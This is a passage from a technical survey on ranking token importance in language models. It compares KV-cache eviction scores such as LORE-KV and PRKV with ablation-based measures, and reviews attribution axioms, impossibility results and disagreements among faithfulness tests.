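On RULER, nearly all the loss in accuracy came from the head scores. The groups with the highest scores can keep most of the text, so a poor ranking of tokens does little harm there, as long as the right groups get the space. On HumanEval, the two changes reduced the number of problems solved by similar amounts, nine and then seven out of 164. The reference ranking of heads is based on attention, so it can't show which heads an answer depends on, but the drop in accuracy is separate evidence that the choice of heads matters.

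### Which queries define importance

When a system evicts tokens, the queries that will later read the cache don't exist yet. In *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (October 2026), Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues estimate these queries with a method called LORE-KV. The model first writes four continuations of eight tokens each. LORE-KV scores every prompt token by its output perturbation for the queries in these continuations and in the last 32 prompt tokens. It then discards the continuations, and the model starts its real answer with the reduced cache.

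Bilal and colleagues varied the queries and the score separately. The table shows Mistral-7B's average LongBench results with 128 tokens kept. With the full cache, the average was 42.51.

| Continuations | Score | LongBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output perturbation | 35.87 |
| One | Output perturbation | 39.81 |
| Four | Output perturbation | 40.28 |
| Four | Attention | 40.19 |
| Four | AnDPro's score | 40.24 |

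In this test, the choice of queries mattered far more than the choice of score. Adding a single continuation raised the average by 3.94 points. Replacing output perturbation with plain attention lowered it by 0.09, less than the variation between runs with different random continuations.

PeekKV's results are consistent with this. On RULER with a 3% budget, accuracy was 81.1% using scores from the first content token, 66.4% using scores from the last 32 prompt tokens, and 61.0% using scores from the first generated token, whether or not it was a content token. But Bilal and colleagues compared the scores only on LongBench, where DropKV's advantage was also small. Value vectors may matter more when the answer depends on one item in a long text.

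To check the selected tokens, Bilal and colleagues had the model answer with its full cache and recorded the actual queries. They applied output perturbation to these queries to find the tokens that the answer would have needed most, which they call the future-query oracle. The rule kept 50% of the oracle's tokens with only the prompt's queries and 63% with the continuations. Every rule had to keep about 33 of the 128 tokens, including the sink and the end of the prompt. If the percentages count these required tokens, agreement on the other 95 rose from about 33% to 50%.

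### High correlation, different tokens

Bilal and colleagues also compared LORE-KV with a rule based on attention from the end of the prompt. On LongBench, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, but the rules shared only 82% of the tokens they kept. On RULER, the correlation was lower, at 0.87, but the shared fraction was higher, at 86%.

This can happen because a correlation covers all the tokens, and both rules discard nearly all of them. Suppose two scores rank 4,096 tokens identically, except that the second ranking swaps the first 128 tokens with the next 128. Their Spearman correlation is 0.9996, but with a budget of 128 they keep none of the same tokens. In a less extreme example from the comparison with the oracle, the rule that used only the prompt's queries had a correlation of about 0.80 to 0.85 with the oracle in most layers but kept only half of the tokens that the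 oracle kept.

The shared fraction is more relevant for eviction, but it counts all disagreements equally. Swapping a token just above the cutoff with one just below it may do little harm because their effects are almost equal, yet this lowers the shared fraction as much as losing the one token that contains the answer.

### Later attention and the final answer

Some studies judge a token's importance by the attention it later receives. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Kim and Park, November 2026) does this for a method called PRKV. Like TokenRank, PRKV applies PageRank to attention, but its random jumps favour recent tokens, and it multiplies the resulting scores by the lengths of the value vectors. One version builds its network from the recent tokens and a few selected earlier ones, and the other connects any two tokens that the same recent queries attend to.

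In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the PageRank scores were better than current attention, recency or word frequency at predicting which tokens would later receive the most attention. But later attention is only a proxy for the effect of removing a token, and it has the same faults as attention weights in general.

The oracle of Bilal and colleagues comes closer to causal importance because it includes the values and measures a change in the attention output, but it does not measure the effect on the model's answer. It also uses the same formula as LORE-KV's own score, which gives LORE-KV an advantage over rules with other formulas. This advantage does not affect the rise from 0.50 to 0.63, because only the queries changed, not the formula.

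Kim and Park compared the model's output probabilities with the full cache and with the reduced one. Evicting tokens by PageRank score changed these probabilities least among the methods tested. Of these references, this one comes closest to measuring the effect on the model's final answer, but it evaluates a whole set of evictions and doesn't show that the score ranks individual tokens correctly.

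The advantage didn't always carry over to benchmarks. With 90% of the cache removed, the better version of PRKV beat the best competing rule on LongBench in Llama-3.1-8B, by 36.9 to 35.8. In Gemma-3-12B it lost to a rule based on the latest token's attention, by 37.6 to 38.4.

### Why a poor ranking can still score well

Benchmark accuracy measures the answer itself, but it can stay high after eviction even if the ranking of tokens is poor. If a text repeats its information, many different selections of tokens are good enough. For example, one RULER task asks for the most frequent words in a text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, StreamingLLM, which does not identify important tokens, beat every other rule on this task in all three models, and even the full cache. With a 5% budget, it still kept more than 6,000 tokens of text, presumably enough to show which words were common.

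StreamingLLM, which ignores content when choosing which tokens to keep, achieved about a fifth of the full cache's accuracy on RULER but 64% to 78% of the full cache's average score on LongBench. A good ranking of tokens therefore has less room to improve results on LongBench than on RULER.

Bilal and colleagues counted how many tokens matching the correct answer each eviction rule kept. On LongBench, rules that used only the prompt kept about 2.8% of them, roughly the same share as they kept of all tokens. AnDPro, one of these rules, still scored 38.96, or 92% of the full-cache average. The count includes matching words unrelated to the question, so it doesn't prove the model lost the relevant ones. Still, the score would be hard to explain if the model needed most of these tokens in every head. Other heads may have kept them, or later positions may already have copied their information.

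Eviction can improve results. PRKV raised Llama-3.1-8B's LongBench average from 45.4 to 47.5 by removing half of the cache. Removing distracting text may help the model, so a token whose removal has a large effect can still be a good one to evict, although a ranking by the size of ablation effects would keep it.

These benchmarks also test only sufficiency, because the model always keeps the highest-scoring tokens. Testing comprehensiveness would mean evicting those tokens instead.

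## What a faithful importance measure must satisfy

A good benchmark score doesn't show that an eviction rule ranks tokens correctly, and a heat map that convinces readers may still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often confuse plausible explanations, which people find convincing, with faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They say an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on a convincing but wrong account of why a model expects a defendant to reoffend.

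An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better at their task because they trust the model when the highlights look sensible, but the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's decisions. Tests of faithfulness should therefore not depend on people's opinions of an explanation or on answers that people have labelled as correct.

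Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. Scores can likewise meet each of the following requirements to different degrees.

### A target and a fair comparison

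Anyone proposing an importance score must state which units it ranks, which intervention's effect it predicts, and which output that effect is measured in. In the head with three tokens, masking and zeroing ranked the tokens differently, so no single ranking could be correct for both. Attention weights presented simply as "importance" fail this requirement, because no experiment could then show them to be wrong.

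*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful to a model, for a given family of interventions and a given tolerance, if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance. The definition also requires that training prepared the model for the altered states. This would rule out most of the ablations discussed so far, since few models learn to work with a head set to zero. The requirement makes sense for finding out what a model normally relies on, but not for predicting what happens when an engineer deletes the head.

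The score must also predict effects that were not used to choose it, because the best of many candidates will fit some data by luck. It must beat trivial scores such as position, which attention flow failed to do. One way to check whether a score depends on more than position is to remove all information about the text from it and see whether its ranking changes. Jin and colleagues did this for effective resistance, the score that lets current spread over all routes. In one version, the strength of each link depended on how sensitive one position's output was to another position's input. Setting every link to the same constant gave almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 in two models. The original ranking therefore depended almost entirely on the tokens' positions.

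Researchers should also compare a score's correlation with the measured effects to the noise ceiling. By the earlier formula, RIFT's correlations were 59% to 76% of the ceiling in the nine sets of prompts. The comparison matters most for tokens with small effects. Among the less relevant words of the Wikipedia questions, RIFT's correlations with the effects were only 0.44 and 0.42 in the two models. But the effects of two replacements of the same word correlated at only 0.43 and 0.44, which puts the ceiling at about 0.78, so RIFT reached more than half of it. The angle-based proxy for attention heads was far below its ceiling.

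### Different ablations, top tokens and signs

If a score is meant to measure importance in general, its ranking should hold under more than one reasonable ablation. Otherwise it may be predicting the damage done by a particular replacement value. The gradient-based methods in *Matryoshka attribution* failed this requirement. A score for cache eviction only needs to predict the effects of masking.

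This question is open for RIFT. Jin and colleagues also compared it with two measures of how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but neither measure is an ablation. RIFT beat position, rollout and flow on six of the seven synthetic sets for one measure and on five for the other, a less consistent lead than it had with word replacements.

The score should also rank the top tokens correctly, since few people read a whole ranking. A high correlation doesn't guarantee this. On the synthetic prompts, RIFT ranked a word from a relevant record above a word from outside those records 95% to 99% of the time. Rollout did so 58% to 73% of the time and flow 43% to 61%, where chance is 50%. On the Wikipedia questions, rollout ranked the answer word first in at most 13 of the 64 prompts for each model.

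If a score can be negative, whether its sign predicts anything about the model's answer needs a separate test. Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by the absolute values of their contribution weights, so their removal experiments don't show this. The sign may not be predictive, because the attention output can push towards a wrong answer, and a token that opposes the output then helps.

A score meant to describe pairs of tokens must predict what happens when both are removed. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps treat the parts of a text as contributing independently, which is false for phrases such as "never fails to impress".

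### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

Different weights can produce exactly the same model. A score should not change when someone rewrites the weights in this way, since no ablation effect on the answer does. Take the value matrix $W_V$ and output matrix $W_O$ of one head. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(x_j W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O) = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector the head reads at token $j$. The right-hand side is the projected value vector, so it stays the same. If $M$ doubles every entry, the value matrix doubles, the output matrix halves, and the length of every raw value vector doubles.

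This doesn't affect the ranking within one head, but it can when a researcher adds up scores over heads. Suppose attention times raw value length gives token A 0.30 in one head and 0.10 in another, and gives token B 0.20 and 0.18. A leads by 0.40 to 0.38. Doubling the second head's value matrix and halving its output matrix leaves the model's output unchanged, but B now leads by 0.56 to 0.50. If $M$ stretches some directions more than others, the order can change even within one head. For example, raw value vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) have lengths 2 and 1, but tripling the second entry changes the lengths to 2 and 3. Using projected value vectors avoids both problems.

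Some energy scores also fail this test. PiToMe's merging energy depends on the angles between keys, and a similar rewriting of the query and key matrices changes those angles while leaving every attention logit unchanged. In models such as GPT-2, each head adds a learned constant vector to all its keys. Changing that vector causes the kind of shift described earlier, which leaves the output the same but can reorder the pair energies of different queries.

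### The axioms of attribution

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) state a broader version of this requirement, which they call implementation invariance. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. They turned to axioms because they could not tell whether a poor test result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method. They then used the axioms to develop Integrated Gradients.

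Two networks that give the same output for every input also give the same output after a word is deleted from the input, so the effects of deleting words always satisfy implementation invariance. The effects of cutting attention edges need not, because the two networks can use their attention heads differently to compute the same output. When the effects differ, a faithful edge score should differ too.

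Attention weights violate the axiom even when they are used only to score words. If a head's output matrix is zero, changing its queries changes its attention weights without affecting the model's output. Rollout and RIFT average the weights over heads, so their scores would change too. A head is unlikely to have exactly zero output in practice, but the average counts heads that contribute almost nothing as much as any other.

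Input gradients satisfy the axiom, but with language models researchers usually take the gradient with respect to a token's vector, whose coordinates are partly arbitrary. In Llama-style models, rotating every vector in the residual stream doesn't change the outputs if the matrices are adjusted to match. If each entry of a token's vector is multiplied by its gradient, the rotation doesn't change the sum of the products, but it can change the length of the vector they form. In the study of image tokens, the length still predicted the ablation effects better than the sum did, so satisfying the axiom doesn't make a score accurate.

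Jacovi and Goldberg describe two related assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, both too strong for predicting ablation effects. The first is that two models that make the same decisions must have the same explanation. Two models can agree on all ordinary reviews but differ once a word is missing, and a faithful score should then differ between them. The second is that similar inputs with similar outputs must have similar explanations. In the document that gives a date twice, deleting one mention barely changes the text or the answer, but it can make the other mention essential.

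Sensitivity, another axiom, has two parts. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output differs, that feature must get a non-zero score. Sundararajan and colleagues show that plain gradients fail with the function

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output by 1. The second part requires a score of zero for any feature the function never depends on. Attention weights fail this, because the softmax gives every available token a positive weight.

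Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. This requirement can conflict with predicting ablation effects. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). The table compares two methods that satisfy completeness with the effects of setting each variable to zero. Shapley values average the effect of adding a variable over all possible orders.

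| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ablation effects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, but it is not subjective when the goal is to predict the effects of single ablations. Shapley values correctly rank the variables as equal, while Integrated Gradients gives zero to a variable whose removal eliminates the whole output. Neither method gets both effects right, and no complete method could, because the effects add up to 2, which is twice the output. Completeness is therefore reasonable for dividing up credit, but not for predicting what happens when one token is removed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that several sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path from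 the baseline in advance.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that completeness can make a score useless for some purposes. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

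With one feature, completeness forces the score to equal $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Two functions with the same values at $x$ and $x'$ therefore get the same score, even if one is rising at $x$ and the other is falling, so a user can't tell from the score whether increasing the feature would raise the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any model class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, a user who relies on such scores cannot guarantee better results than random guessing.

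This is a worst case over all models in the class, but trained networks also showed the problem. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

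The theorem concerns small changes around the input and assumes that the baseline lies outside that region, so it doesn't rule out predicting the effects of removal. If the baseline represents removal and there is only one feature, $f(x) - f(x')$ is exactly the ablation effect. The theorem also doesn't cover attention weights or RIFT, which are not complete.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend specifying the task and then querying the model directly. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations are enough to test whether any of ten pixels affects a prediction, detecting more than 90% of cases with no false alarms, if the output cannot change too abruptly. Testing the removal of single tokens takes only one evaluation per token.

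*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of all features can be both faithful and stable when features are strongly correlated. Equally good models may then rely on different features, so a faithful ranking has to change from one model to another. This is a problem for conclusions about a dataset or a type of model, but a faithful ranking for a single trained model doesn't need to be stable across models.

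### Whether tests of faithfulness agree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a four-feature model for which three common tests each give a different explanation the best score. The model's output is 20, and removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The first test, infidelity, is the average squared error in an explanation's predictions of these four effects. Of the other two tests, one keeps only the two features that an explanation ranks highest, and the other removes them.

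| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, yet does worst on the other two tests. Removing features 3 and 4 separately lowers the output by 2 and 1, but removing them together lowers it by 19. The tests disagree even without noise or measurement error because they measure different things about a model whose features interact.

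Comparisons on trained models also find limited agreement. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) studied models trained on tabular data. They rebuilt each model's predictions from an explanation alone and measured the accuracy on new data. Their ranking of four explanation methods by this accuracy had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the ranking by infidelity. The average was 0.45 for another common test, which correlates the scores of removed features with the resulting changes in output. Infidelity also failed to detect explanations whose values they had shuffled.

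Faithfulness tests for explanations written in words do no better. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two such tests gave opposite verdicts on 48% of common-sense questions, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited models to create pairs of explanations where they knew which one was faithful. All the tests they tried often failed to beat a random baseline at telling the two apart. These results don't directly concern token scores, but they support the view in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) that validating faithfulness measures is still an open problem.

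*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* reports a counterexample, in which five tests that alter the input and a further check with retraining all ranked the methods in the same order, with the study's own method first. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence if they share a flaw, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies such a flaw in two tests that *HETA* also used. These tests can penalise a method for how its scores are spread out, because the spread affects how much information the altered text loses. The paper proposes a correction that adjusts for the expected loss.

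### Other meanings of importance

Agreement with ablations is arguably only one meaning of importance. When a part is removed, backup heads can compensate and hide what it did in the original run, and retraining tests measure something else. Shanklin and colleagues support this view with the general argument that only a definite claim can be accurate, and a list of scores is not a definite claim until someone decides what the scores are for.

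Their example is US credit law, under which a lender must state the principal reasons for refusing a loan. Official guidance lets the lender find these reasons by comparing the applicant with either the average of applicants who only just passed or the average of all applicants. The two comparisons could produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the lender could defend either.

Madsen and colleagues raise a related objection to the early correlation studies, which compared attention with gradients and leave-one-out effects. Those are also measures of importance and are not guaranteed to be faithful, so attention's agreement or disagreement with them proves little. The objection is good against the comparison with gradients, because two proxies can be wrong in the same way, but weaker against leave-one-out effects, which directly measure what happens when a word is missing.

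Importance has several meanings, but a score still has to be tested against the one that fits its use. A score used to find what was enough to produce an answer should be tested by restoring values, and one used to find what a new model could do without should be tested by retraining. Deleting passages from a prompt or evicting tokens from a cache is an ablation, so the relevant meaning of importance for those uses is the ablation effect.

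### Seven scores against the requirements

The table compares the main scores against the requirements. The shares of the noise ceiling and the comparisons with position come from Jin and colleagues' word-replacement experiments, where "attention weight" means the largest weight from the answer position in any layer. "Not tested" means that no published study appears to have made the comparison; for several ablations, the comparison must use the same tokens. None of the seven scores represents interactions between tokens.

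| Score | Target | Beats position | Share of noise ceiling | Holds for several ablations | Finds the top tokens | Sign | Unchanged by rescaling or shifting within a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | none stated | yes | 42% to 68% | not tested | partly | not claimed | yes |
| Pair energy | none stated | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not claimed | only within one query |
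| Rollout | none stated | in 7 of 9 sets | 3% to 42% | not tested | rarely | not claimed | yes |
| Value-weighted attention | zeroing in one head | not tested | not tested | not tested | better than attention | not claimed | only with projected value vectors |
| Contribution weight | share of the attention output | not tested | not tested | not tested | best of four scores, sinks excluded | claimed, not tested | yes |
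| Gradient scores | small changes in the input | yes | about 20% to 40% | mixed results | mostly, for images | partly tested | yes |
| RIFT | replacing a word | yes | 59% to 76% | not tested | yes | not claimed | yes |
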